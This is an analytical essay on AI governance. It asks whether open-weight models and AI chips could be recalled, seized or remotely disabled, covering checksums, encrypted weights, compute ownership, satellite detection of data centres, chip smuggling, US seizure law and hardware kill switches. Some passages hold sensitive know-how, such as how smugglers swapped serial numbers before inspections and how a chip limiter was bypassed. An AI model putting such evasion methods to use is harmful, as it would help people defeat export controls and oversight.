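Access to published weights is probably most vulnerable at Hugging Face, the hub that hosts over 3 million models. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) identifies distribution platforms and the companies that deploy models as the main remaining points of control after release. On 3 September 2026, Nvidia announced an agreement to buy Hugging Face for $12.93 billion. The deal should close in the first half of 2027, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia confirms $12.93BN purchase of Hugging Face* (2026). Nvidia says the hub will remain open to the whole AI industry, and it has a commercial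 reason to keep it open, since people who download models need chips to run them. But if the deal closes, the world's best-known maker of AI chips will also own the main source of models. The American government would then have unusually strong leverage over the hub's owner, because it already controls where Nvidia may sell its best chips.

Private copies of the weights would survive the loss of Hugging Face, but users would lose its search page, its documentation and the default address that much software uses to fetch models. Alternatives exist, including ModelScope in China, and a consolidator limited to one country could not close them all. Even so, losing Hugging Face would deter many casual users.

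### Telling a genuine copy from a fake

Once the official page is gone, people have to get the model from strangers, which is risky. CSO Online's *Malicious Hugging Face model masquerading as OpenAI release hits 244K downloads* (May 2026) described a fake version of an OpenAI model that copied the real model's description almost word for word and installed password-stealing software on Windows computers. A consolidator could publish similar fakes, some with malicious software and others with subtly damaged weights, until people stopped trusting any copy they found.

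A checksum largely solves the problem of checking whether a copy of a model from an unknown source is genuine. It is a short number that a standard formula calculates from a file's contents. The most common formula, SHA-256, always produces 64 characters, however large the file is. Changing even one digit of one weight produces a completely different checksum, and no one knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same checksum. Someone who gets a model from a stranger can therefore calculate its checksum and compare it with the one the developer published. If they match, the copy is genuine, whoever supplied it.

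The user needs a trustworthy record of the correct checksum. If the only surviving checksum comes from the same stranger as the file, a match shows only that the file arrived intact. Checksums are easy to preserve because those for a thousand files take up only about 64 kilobytes. People could print them in a book or keep them on millions of phones. A library without room for the weights could still store the checksums and help people verify copies decades later.

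A checksum can't show that a model was safe when its developer released it. It also can't match a compressed or altered version to the original, because any change to the file changes the checksum. The person who made the altered version can publish a new checksum, but users then have to trust that person. Users also have to check everything that comes with the weights, since the attack in the fake OpenAI release was hidden in an accompanying program.

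### Weights that developers could still control

Developers could instead try to publish models in a form that makes recall possible, most directly by encrypting the weights. The user's chip would decrypt them only after receiving a key. If keys expired, the developer could end the use of every copy by refusing to renew the keys, without having to find the copies. Tse and colleagues consider encrypted weights and key management inside the chip promising in concept, but report that nobody has yet demonstrated them on a frontier model.

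The term "licence-locked" can refer to a technical lock or merely a legal condition. Legal conditions are already common, but they are weak. Meta's licence forbade military use of its models, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that the models were used for Chinese military purposes anyway. With a technical lock, the software would check for a valid licence before running the model. This would give the developer real power only if users couldn't change the software, which is why the serious proposals rely on chips.

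Encryption would mostly move the problem from the file to the hardware, because it needs chips that keep the decrypted weights from the chips' owners. A single leaked copy of the decrypted weights would be as hard to recall as LLaMA. Encryption also wouldn't affect models that developers have already published. As long as some developers offered unencrypted models of similar quality, people who cared about independence would choose those. A consolidator would therefore need to make every important developer adopt encryption, and if it could do that, it could probably stop them from publishing weights at all.

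Tamper-resistant training tries to make a model's safeguards very hard to remove, so that even someone with the weights couldn't use it to, say, design a pathogen. Anyone could still copy and run the model. Tse and colleagues report that researchers have defeated leading methods with a little further training, and Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, treat tamper resistance as an unsolved problem. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data seems to give longer-lasting protection, because the model never learns it, although a user can still supply the missing information later. Some researchers are trying to put selected abilities into separate modules that the developer can withhold, but so far they have done this only with small models.

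These methods have good uses against terrorists and criminals. But a consolidator could also use them to limit open models, by allowing developers to publish only those that lacked the abilities it feared, such as finding weaknesses in software. People could keep their copies permanently, but the copies would pose no threat to the consolidator.

The best time to act is before publication. Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to approved security partners, then more widely as a hosted model, and only later as downloadable weights. Until that last step, Z.AI alone controlled the model, and a government could have stopped the release with one order to the company. A day after publication, the government might have had to find copies of the weights on thousands of disks.

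### What a surviving file makes possible

The first premise of the durability argument looks very secure for popular small models. It probably also holds for the largest open models for some years, unless a consolidator attacks the hubs and data centres before many people have made their own copies. It is less certain over decades, because survival then depends on a few people replacing their disks and keeping good records.

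Even one intact copy can undo a recall quickly if people are free to share it. Suppose that sending the 765-gigabyte DeepSeek model takes 17 hours, and that everyone who has a copy keeps sending it to one new person at a time. The number of copies would double every 17 hours and pass a thousand after about a week. The consolidator would have to keep people from sharing the file for as long as it wanted the recall to last, perhaps by making possession a crime.

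But sharing the file doesn't give people the hardware to run it. Someone with a hidden copy of DeepSeek's model still needs hundreds of gigabytes of memory to use it.

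## How much AI hardware could be seized

The second premise of the durability argument is that enough hardware stays outside the consolidator's control. The simplest way to make that premise false would be to seize the machines. Seizure is easiest when the machines sit in a few places, outsiders can find those places, the owners can't move the hardware in time, and the consolidator's own law covers both the site and the owner. A large data centre in the consolidator's own country meets all four conditions, unlike a gaming computer in a flat abroad, which meets none. Most of the compute that firms use for AI is in data centres, but some useful models run on gaming computers. A consolidator could therefore capture most of the world's compute and still miss a very large number of working machines.

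### The companies that own the chips

The research group Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The group measures compute in H100-equivalents, which compare chips by the number of 8-bit calculations they can do each second. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so each one counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips totaling roughly 20 million H100-equivalents had been sold by the end of 2025, which would give the five companies about 14 million.

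Ownership of AI compute is a little less concentrated than Stead and Hobbs suggest when they claim that three companies control over two-thirds of it. Of the five companies, Google had about a quarter of the total, Meta about a tenth, and the other three roughly 36% together. Google and any two of those three therefore had at most about 61%. But the difference between three companies and five hardly matters to someone planning a seizure.

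No public register of AI chips exists, so Epoch AI estimates who owns them from sales. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, has disclosed that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among those customers, then checks the result against each company's equipment spending. It assigns the chips that Google and Amazon design to those two companies, and Huawei's chips to Chinese customers as a whole.

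The results are uncertain, particularly for Oracle, which analysts have covered less. They are also a year old, because the group left out data from early 2026 until they were final. Some chips in the total had probably not been installed yet. The method starts from sales of data-centre chips, so it leaves out gaming cards, laptops and phones.

Epoch AI has no full breakdown of the other 29%, which includes Chinese companies, SpaceX, national laboratories, ordinary firms that buy their own chips, and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave, which has 850 megawatts of data centres. A consolidator would have to deal with more owners, but many of them also keep their chips in large buildings, so it wouldn't have to search people's homes.

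Some of the best-known AI developers own hardly any chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and Anthropic about 1.2 million, nearly all of them rented. A government that controlled the large cloud companies could therefore shut down two leading developers.

### The countries where the chips are

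A government also needs to know which country each chip is in. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records to estimate that 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Customs records work well for this because companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* ("The United States has over 70% of global AI compute and is pulling further ahead of China"). The American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China has about 18% of the chips by number, but many of them are weaker models.

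Other estimates give the United States a similar share but differ on China's. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts the United States at about 75% and China at 15%, but its list of machines covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* puts Europe and China at around 5% each. Its figure for China comes from ownership data that normally exclude smuggled chips, which may explain much of the gap with the customs estimate.

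The American government can't automatically seize everything American companies own. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes activities linked to a country's companies from those on its territory, and notes that neither connection alone gives the country's government control. The American government could order Microsoft to shut down a data centre in Malaysia, for example, but the Malaysian police control the road to it. If Malaysia wanted to keep the site open, it could take over the building and try to run it without Microsoft's help.

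Suppose the United States seized every AI chip on its soil but none abroad. If the customs shares roughly match the distribution of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, about 5.6 million would remain in other countries. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running Llama 3.1 405B takes at least eight H100s, so the remaining chips could run 700,000 copies at once, and each copy can serve many people. If China also seized its own chips, about 3.6 million H100-equivalents would remain, enough for 450,000 copies.

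These calculations are generous about how much compute would be left, since many of the remaining chips belong to American companies or are used for other work. Even so, they suggest that if one or two powers seized only the hardware on their own territory, plenty of compute for inference would remain elsewhere. People inside those countries would be much worse off, because they could use foreign chips only over a network connection, if at all.

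### Finding data centres from the outside

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its public database of data centres covered 46% of the world's AI compute, though the true share could be anywhere from 30% to 79%. The database has only 99 sites. Epoch AI puts the largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The five largest sites by compute have 4.9 million in total, equal to nearly a quarter of what the whole world had bought by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for compute at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

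Researchers found these places with news reports, building permits and commercial satellite photographs. A modern AI data centre looks like a warehouse, but it usually has rows of large cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. The cooling units also help researchers estimate how many chips are inside, because almost all the electricity the chips use turns into heat. Researchers count the units and their fans, work out how much heat they can remove, and convert that into electrical power. They can then divide that figure by the power each chip and its supporting equipment need.

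In one check, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, at a Google building in Omaha. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure implied by the water flow in a permit. The results are usually less precise. Six sources gave figures between 139 and 190 megawatts for each building at OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas.

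The method works abroad too. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates from satellite images and other evidence that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, compared with 0.84 at Colossus 2. China depends on less efficient chips, so the same amount of compute needs more power and cooling, which makes it easier to spot. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends such images as one way to verify future agreements on AI, but a consolidator could also use them to identify targets.

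The database misses a lot. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside but can house tens of thousands of AI chips, and sites under 100 megawatts may add up to a significant share of the total. Outsiders also often can't tell which company is using a building. A government would know much more than these researchers because it could read electricity meters, customs declarations and tax returns, and could require Nvidia to hand over its delivery records.

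Moving the hardware out in time would be difficult. A standard server with eight H100s weighs about 130 kilograms, so 100,000 chips would fill 12,500 servers weighing over 1,600 tonnes. The new site would also need enough electricity and cooling to run them. A single server is much easier to move, because two people can put it in a van. It draws roughly 10 kilowatts, about as much as an electric car charging at home, which is too little to show up in a satellite photograph.

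### What runs on a home computer

Whether a model fits on a home computer depends mostly on memory. A model's size in bytes is its number of parameters, or weights, times the number of bits used for each, divided by eight. A model with 30 billion parameters at 4 bits each therefore needs 30 billion × 4 ÷ 8 = 15 billion bytes, or 15 gigabytes. It fits on a good gaming card with 24 gigabytes of memory and leaves room for the text the model is working on. A model with a trillion parameters needs 500 gigabytes at the same precision, which is far too much for any gaming card.

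| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits | What can hold the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 8 GB | 4 GB | Most recent laptops |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 30 GB | 15 GB | A good gaming card |
| 405 billion | 810 GB | 405 GB | 203 GB | Three H100s |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | Seven H100s |

Current models for home machines include Muse Glimmer and the 56-gigabyte Qwen model on Pirate Face. If the Qwen file uses 16 bits per parameter, the model has about 28 billion parameters, and the compressed 12-gigabyte version stores each in about 3.4 bits. Models usually lose little ability at 4 bits but get noticeably worse below that. Even uncompressed, models of this size store fewer facts than the largest ones and are less reliable on long, complicated tasks.

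Speed isn't much of an obstacle. To produce each token, a card has to read the weights it is using from memory. A good gaming card can read about 1,000 gigabytes a second, so if each token requires reading 15 gigabytes of weights, the card can produce at most about 67 tokens a second, several times faster than most people read.

Some private owners can run much larger models on ordinary servers. A server with 768 gigabytes of main memory can hold a 500-gigabyte model. That memory is slower than a gaming card's, and at 400 gigabytes a second the server would need more than a second to read all the weights for a single token. But many of the largest open models are mixtures of experts, which use only a small part of their weights at a time. If the 500-gigabyte model had a trillion parameters and used 32 billion of them for each token, the server would read only 16 gigabytes per token and could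 produce up to 25 tokens a second. A small company could hide such a server in a cupboard and serve a few people at once.

Seizing all this hardware would be a huge job. The United States has about 130 million households. If 10,000 teams each searched eight homes a day, they would need about four and a half years to visit every home once. By then, people whose homes had already been searched could have bought or borrowed other computers. Purchase records would help the teams choose where to go first, but many cards have been resold.

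If ten million people each had a suitable card with a fifth of an H100's capacity, together they would have two million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Each card would have to run its own small model, so they couldn't use this compute the way OpenAI does. But if a consolidator found and seized 99% of the cards, 100,000 people could still use AI at home.

### Why home computers can't easily train a frontier model

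A single machine can run a finished model alone, but machines training a large model together must communicate constantly. Each machine works through different examples and calculates how the weights should change. The machines then combine their adjustments before starting the next step. For a model with 30 billion parameters, one set of adjustments at 16 bits takes up 60 gigabytes. A data-centre link of 400 gigabits a second can send that in 1.2 seconds, but a home connection of 100 megabits a second takes 80 minutes. Over the home connection, sending the adjustments for a run of 100,000 steps would take about 15 years.

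Researchers have found ways to avoid much of this delay. If each machine takes 500 steps on its own before sharing its changes, the same run spends only about 11 days on communication. But training also needs much more memory than inference. The usual method stores several numbers for each parameter, about 16 bytes in all, so a 30-billion-parameter model needs about 480 gigabytes. Volunteers would have to split the model across dozens of gaming cards, which would need to exchange data at every step.

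According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run so far reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a frontier model. That run used specialised AI chips in different places, so it is weak evidence of what phones and laptops could do. Pilz and colleagues found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, the frontier was at today's decentralised scale about five years ago. Training methods have improved since then, so a decentralised group could make a better model with the same compute than the leading developers could then, but it would be far behind them today.

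Astral Codex Ten also cites an estimate from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China jointly regulate AI chips. The estimate is that training one frontier model would take about 5–10% of the world's phones and computers, or hundreds of millions of devices, linked together. The essay concludes that not even the Chinese government could organise this secretly, which seems right. An underground movement opposing a consolidator would have fewer resources and even more need for secrecy.

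Seizing data centres could stop independent groups from training new frontier models long before it stopped them from running existing ones. People could still adapt small models on their own machines.

### Chip smuggling as a test of concealment

The best evidence on whether people can hide AI chips from a powerful government comes from smuggling. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022, but *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), cites an estimate that smugglers got more than 450,000 of them into China in 2024 and 2025.

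That is very close to the 466,000 chips in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The researchers first added up the cases in indictments and news reports, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. As a separate check, they multiplied the number of illegal sellers in China by the amount each one seemed to sell. Combining the two methods gave 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

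The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling investigators miss. The researchers guessed that investigators catch about a quarter of it, but allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Other evidence suggests smuggling on a large scale. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers moved about 140,000 chips in 2024. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

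The known smuggling cases vary widely in size. American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers, with perhaps 80,000 chips, to a front company, while a college student took six. Smugglers have also fooled inspectors. The analyst Gregory Allen told a House of Representatives committee that some had copied the serial numbers of servers already in China and attached them to other machines before an inspection.

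This shows that an owner can keep large numbers of chips from a government that wants to find them. But the smugglers only had to get the chips into a country that would shelter them, and opponents of a consolidator might not have such a country. Selling the restricted chips is not illegal in China, and dealers there advertised them openly enough for journalists to count the sellers. Buyers could install the chips in ordinary data centres without worrying about the local police. If China and the United States were working together, or if one actor dominated both countries, many of those chips would be easy to find. Smuggling is therefore good evidence that hardware would survive a seizure by one country, but much weaker evidence that it would survive a worldwide one.

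The amount of hardware that escapes seizure also matters. The smuggled chips were about a third of China's AI compute but only 3% of the world's. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, thinks a secret project with 100,000 AI chips would gain little strategic advantage while large legal data centres still existed, but might gain a lot if everyone else had dismantled theirs. A consolidator would presumably keep its own data centres, so opponents with 100,000 hidden H100s couldn't match its compute. They could still run 12,500 copies of Llama 3.1 405B, which would be extremely useful for research, planning and software.

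### The legal routes to seizure in the United States

American law makes it easier for the government to direct the use of private computers than to take them. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and fill them before other orders. It also lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities. A president might use these powers to claim most of a cloud company's capacity, which would push out other customers without the government removing any chips. The original Act also allowed the government to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953.

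A president who seized data centres without permission from Congress would face the precedent of *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered his commerce secretary to take over most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do so. Five years earlier, Congress had considered giving presidents a similar power and decided against it. In an influential concurring opinion, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress.

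The ruling still leaves several lawful routes. Congress could pass a law authorising a seizure, but the Fifth Amendment would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation. This would be expensive. Epoch AI puts the cost of servers and network equipment at about $26 billion per gigawatt, so the equipment in the 99 sites it tracks, which total 15.7 gigawatts, would have cost about $408 billion new. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 already lets the president take possession of a facility whose owner refuses a compulsory order for the armed forces. However, it covers orders for articles and materials, so it isn't clear that refusing to provide computing time would count.

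The government has more freedom with foreign owners. In a declared emergency, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets it freeze foreign property, but it can confiscate that property only during armed hostilities or after an attack, and only from those involved. Prosecutors can also ask courts to order the forfeiture of illegally exported chips. None of these powers clearly allows a president to collect the gaming computers of law-abiding Americans, so a consolidator that wanted those computers would probably need to make it a crime to own them or use them for AI.

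A government that expected to lose in court might try anyway. Truman held the steel mills for about eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. He left the companies' presidents in charge of the mills, and a consolidator could do the same with data centres. Ordering five companies to serve only approved customers would be simpler than replacing their engineers with soldiers. The executives could refuse, and the courts might support them, but this protection works only if the government still obeys the courts.

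Other countries face fewer obstacles to seizing chips. China's National Defence Mobilisation Law of 2010, for example, allows the state to requisition civilian property, and Chinese courts are unlikely to stop the Communist Party from using that power. The chips remaining after an American seizure might therefore also be under government control.

### Attacks on data centres

A consolidator could also destroy hardware it cannot seize. In the first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that another strike had damaged a site in Bahrain. The attacks interrupted cloud services, and Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions. These reports are credible because Amazon had little to gain from telling customers that its buildings were unsafe.

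The strikes show that even a country under heavy bombardment can damage data centres in neighbouring states. They also show the value of spare capacity elsewhere, since customers with copies of their data in Europe or Asia could carry on. In April, Epoch AI judged that a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail the growth of AI compute, although it could slow data centre construction and disrupt investment from the Gulf.

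A much stronger attacker could hit more sites, or cut power to many at once by destroying power stations and transmission lines. But it would lose the chips it destroyed and risk war with the countries it attacked, so it would have good reason to try threats first. Bombing gaming computers would make little sense, because even a cheap attack drone costs several times as much as the computer it would destroy.

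## Disabling or restricting chips remotely

A consolidator that could disable chips remotely wouldn't need to find or bomb them. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are features in a chip or its firmware that report on how its owner uses it or restrict what the owner can do with it. Most people who propose them want to catch smugglers or check that countries are keeping to a treaty. But a consolidator could use the same features to stop chips from running while they were still in their owners' hands, which would make the second premise of the durability argument false.

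### Working out where a chip is

Location verification usually relies on timing. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it, producing a code that no device without the key can produce. The server checks the code and measures how long the reply took. Because nothing travels faster than light, the reply time sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

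Suppose the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, or 5 milliseconds each way. Light travels 300,000 km a second, so the chip is at most 0.005 × 300,000 = 1,500 km away. Signals in glass fibre travel at about two-thirds of that speed, which reduces the limit to about 1,000 km. Cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays, so the chip is probably closer. If the server is in Singapore, even the 1,500 km limit rules out mainland China, because the island of Hainan is almost 2,000 km away. The chip could still be in Singapore, Malaysia or much of Indonesia. Servers in other places can narrow down the location, since the chip must be within the distance limit for each server.

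An owner can delay a reply to make a chip look further away but can't make it look closer. A server in Singapore can't get a reply from a chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, in less than 25 milliseconds. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* therefore rates timing as harder to fake than GPS, though much less precise. It also found that software alone could probably verify location fairly cheaply. The method depends on the chip's key staying secret, because another machine with a copy could answer from an approved place.

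CSET compared the main methods in 2026, and Tavenner interviewed one of its researchers, Jacob Feldgoise, about the results. CSET required each method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only timing and physical inspections met all four requirements. Others, including GPS, video inspections and inventory software, were not secure enough. The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios with different costs and amounts of smuggling. Inspections never caught more diverted chips per dollar than timing did, but Feldgoise still recommends them for following up suspicious results. He thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

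CSET estimates that timing can locate a chip to within about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That leaves an area of about 3,200 square kilometres, twice the size of Greater London. Investigators would know which city to search but would need electricity records or informants to find the building. A chip's location also does not show who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China.

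A consolidator could use location verification to identify chips to investigate, including any that had stopped responding, but would need another mechanism to disable them.

### Firmware, licences and off-switches

Firmware is the basic software that starts and manages a device. With signed firmware, the maker uses a secret key to sign each version, and the chip checks the signature before running it. Nvidia has required signatures on important graphics-card firmware since about 2014. Signing doesn't restrict what owners use the chip for, but if the maker adds a restriction in an update, owners can't easily write their own version without the restriction. They can usually decline the update, though, and would have good reason to if they expected it to restrict them.

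Nvidia tried a restriction of this kind on gaming cards. In February 2021 it released the RTX 3060, which slowed to about half speed when it detected someone mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. A few weeks later, Nvidia accidentally published a driver (software that lets a computer use the card) that removed the limit. By May 2022 miners had software that bypassed the limit on most of the restricted cards. Makers can therefore restrict home hardware, but one mistake can undo a restriction that depends on ordinary software.

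A licence that expires is stricter because the chip stops working unless its owner keeps renewing the licence. The chip produces a random number, which the owner sends to the licence issuer. The issuer adds an allowance, perhaps three months of use or a certain number of calculations, then signs the result and returns it. The chip checks the signature and runs until the allowance is gone. It produces a new random number each time, so a licence can't be reused. The owner could carry these messages on a memory stick, so the chip need not be connected to the internet.

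Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, describes a way to build such licences into the chip itself. Designers would spread 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, and each would check licences and control some essential circuitry. Space would not be much of an obstacle, because the blocks would need under 40,000 transistors each and less than 400 million in total, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100.

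The design still has no working prototype. Ansari cites an estimate that this kind of on-chip control would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to spread widely enough to be useful. If chipmakers had started when the paper appeared in April 2026, the controls would be widespread enough between late 2031 and spring 2034. AI might shorten the design work, but factories would still have to make the chips and customers would have to buy them.

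A remote off-switch can also work by command. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. They moved some of it to Chechnya, where they found that someone had locked it remotely. The lock worked because modern tractors and harvesters connect to a network. An AI server can run without a network, so an owner who feared a shutdown command could disconnect it. Disconnecting wouldn't help against an expiring licence, because the consolidator could disable the chip by not sending a renewal.

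There is no public evidence that AI chips on sale today contain either kind of off-switch. Makers could add a weak version through a firmware or driver update, but it would affect only owners who installed the update.

### Limits on links between chips

Because training depends on fast communication between chips, a consolidator could require that each chip's fast links connect only to a short list of approved chips. Every chip would need its own identity key, and its firmware would have to control the links. Owners could then use small groups of chips freely but couldn't combine them into a large training cluster.

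Fixed limits on the speed of links between chips already exist. After the American export rules of October 2022, Nvidia made the H800, a version of the H100 for China with links less than half as fast. The Chinese company DeepSeek still trained a strong model, V3, on 2,048 H800s by designing its software around the slower links. Lists of approved partner chips would be harder to work around, but no one is known to have used them on AI chips. A maker might be able to add them to some existing chips through firmware.

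Such limits would affect training much more than inference. A rule that allowed groups of eight H100s would still let owners run Llama 3.1 405B but would make it very difficult to train competitive new models. A consolidator might find this compromise attractive because it would provoke less resistance than shutting down everyone's machines, and independent AI would still gradually fall behind.

### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

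The most ambitious proposal combines all these controls in one device. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory inside a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor. All data going in or out would pass through this processor, which could check it against a set of rules. The processor might require a current licence, limit the compute for a training run, or stop the AI chip if it couldn't confirm that it was near a trusted server. It could also encrypt model weights before they left the enclosure, so that only approved devices could read them. Developers would need this sort of hardware to publish encrypted weights and keep control of the keys.

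If anyone tried to open the enclosure, a detection system would erase the secret keys. It could also destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. Petrie and colleagues keep this system separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

But to keep the rules and security up to date, the processor in their design could also require a firmware update at regular intervals, perhaps every three months, and block the chip if none arrived. Whoever signs the updates could therefore disable every chip by withholding them, even though nobody could set off the fuses remotely.

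Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the guarantee processor would slow the AI chip.

| Mechanism | What it needs | Does it exist? | Can makers add it to chips already sold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location verification | A secret key in the chip and trusted servers within range | Yes, in limited use | Sometimes, through software |
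| Signed firmware | A signature check in the chip | Yes, widely | No, but many chips already have it |
| Expiring licence | A signature check and a protected clock or counter | For some software, but only as a proposal for whole AI chips | A weak version, if owners install it |
| Link limits | Identity keys and control of the fast links | Fixed speed limits do; approved lists are a proposal | Perhaps, through firmware |
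| Shutdown command | A connection and firmware that obeys the command | On farm machinery, but not publicly known on AI chips | A weak version, if owners install it |
| Flexible guarantees | A sealed enclosure and a guarantee processor | Only as a design | Not without rebuilding the hardware |

### The Chip Security Act

American politicians have concentrated on verifying chips' location. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Four representatives from each party introduced a House version on 15 May, according to U.S. Congress' *Chip Security Act* (2025). Location verification appealed partly because the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls had too few resources to follow smugglers through long supply chains, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains.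 The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*.

The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department, within a year of the bill becoming law, to mandate a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that companies export or transfer abroad, according to the committee's text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). The mechanism would have to reveal whether someone had illegally diverted a chip, as far as practicable with techniques feasible when the bill became law. It could be software, firmware, hardware or physical security, and Commerce could choose periodic inspections instead of electronic tracking. Rehman objects that "periodic" doesn't mean random, so owners might move chips back into place before a predictable visit.

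This would be a narrow tool for a consolidator because it covers exports, and nearly three-quarters of recent AI compute is inside the United States. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the version now before Congress would allow either location tracking or inventory monitoring. However, CSET judged inventory software insecure.

The bill as introduced mentions stronger controls only as something to study. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, Commerce would have to assess whether further mechanisms were needed, which could check what a chip was computing, slow it down or disable it with a kill switch. The Senate version would also involve the Defense Department. The assessment would put the idea on the government's agenda and might identify a design.

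Congressional leaders have been negotiating to include the Act in the annual defence bill. Faisal reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval they needed on 3 December 2026. They hadn't published the final text by the next day, and it may not include the study of kill switches. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some form of chip tracking will probably become law.

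### The dispute over kill switches

China took the possibility of hidden controls in chips seriously before Congress had voted on the issue. In July 2025 the American government agreed to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, a chip the company had weakened to comply with export rules. On 31 July, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible backdoors in the chip, meaning secret ways for outsiders to access or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking and American experts' claims that Nvidia's technology for locating chips and shutting them down was mature.

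Nvidia denied that the H20 had a backdoor, and no public evidence has contradicted the denial. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that Nvidia's chips had no kill switches and shouldn't have them. He argued that a permanent weakness in the hardware would endanger every customer. He didn't object to optional software that customers control, such as the feature for finding a lost phone.

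The company has since moved towards compulsory tracking. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their own chips. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the tool assesses chips' location from signal delays and data about the servers. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Customers can use the results to satisfy American government audits. Nvidia wanted to help combat smuggling, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026). Three days later, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smuggling was taking place, as Mollman reports in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026).

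Nothing in the announcement suggests that Fleet Intelligence can switch off a chip, so the new rule doesn't contradict Reber. But it does weaken his distinction, because for some customers, software that was optional in 2025 will become a condition of buying chips. Voltgrid News notes that Nvidia hasn't given a start date, listed the chips affected or said what will happen to companies that refuse.

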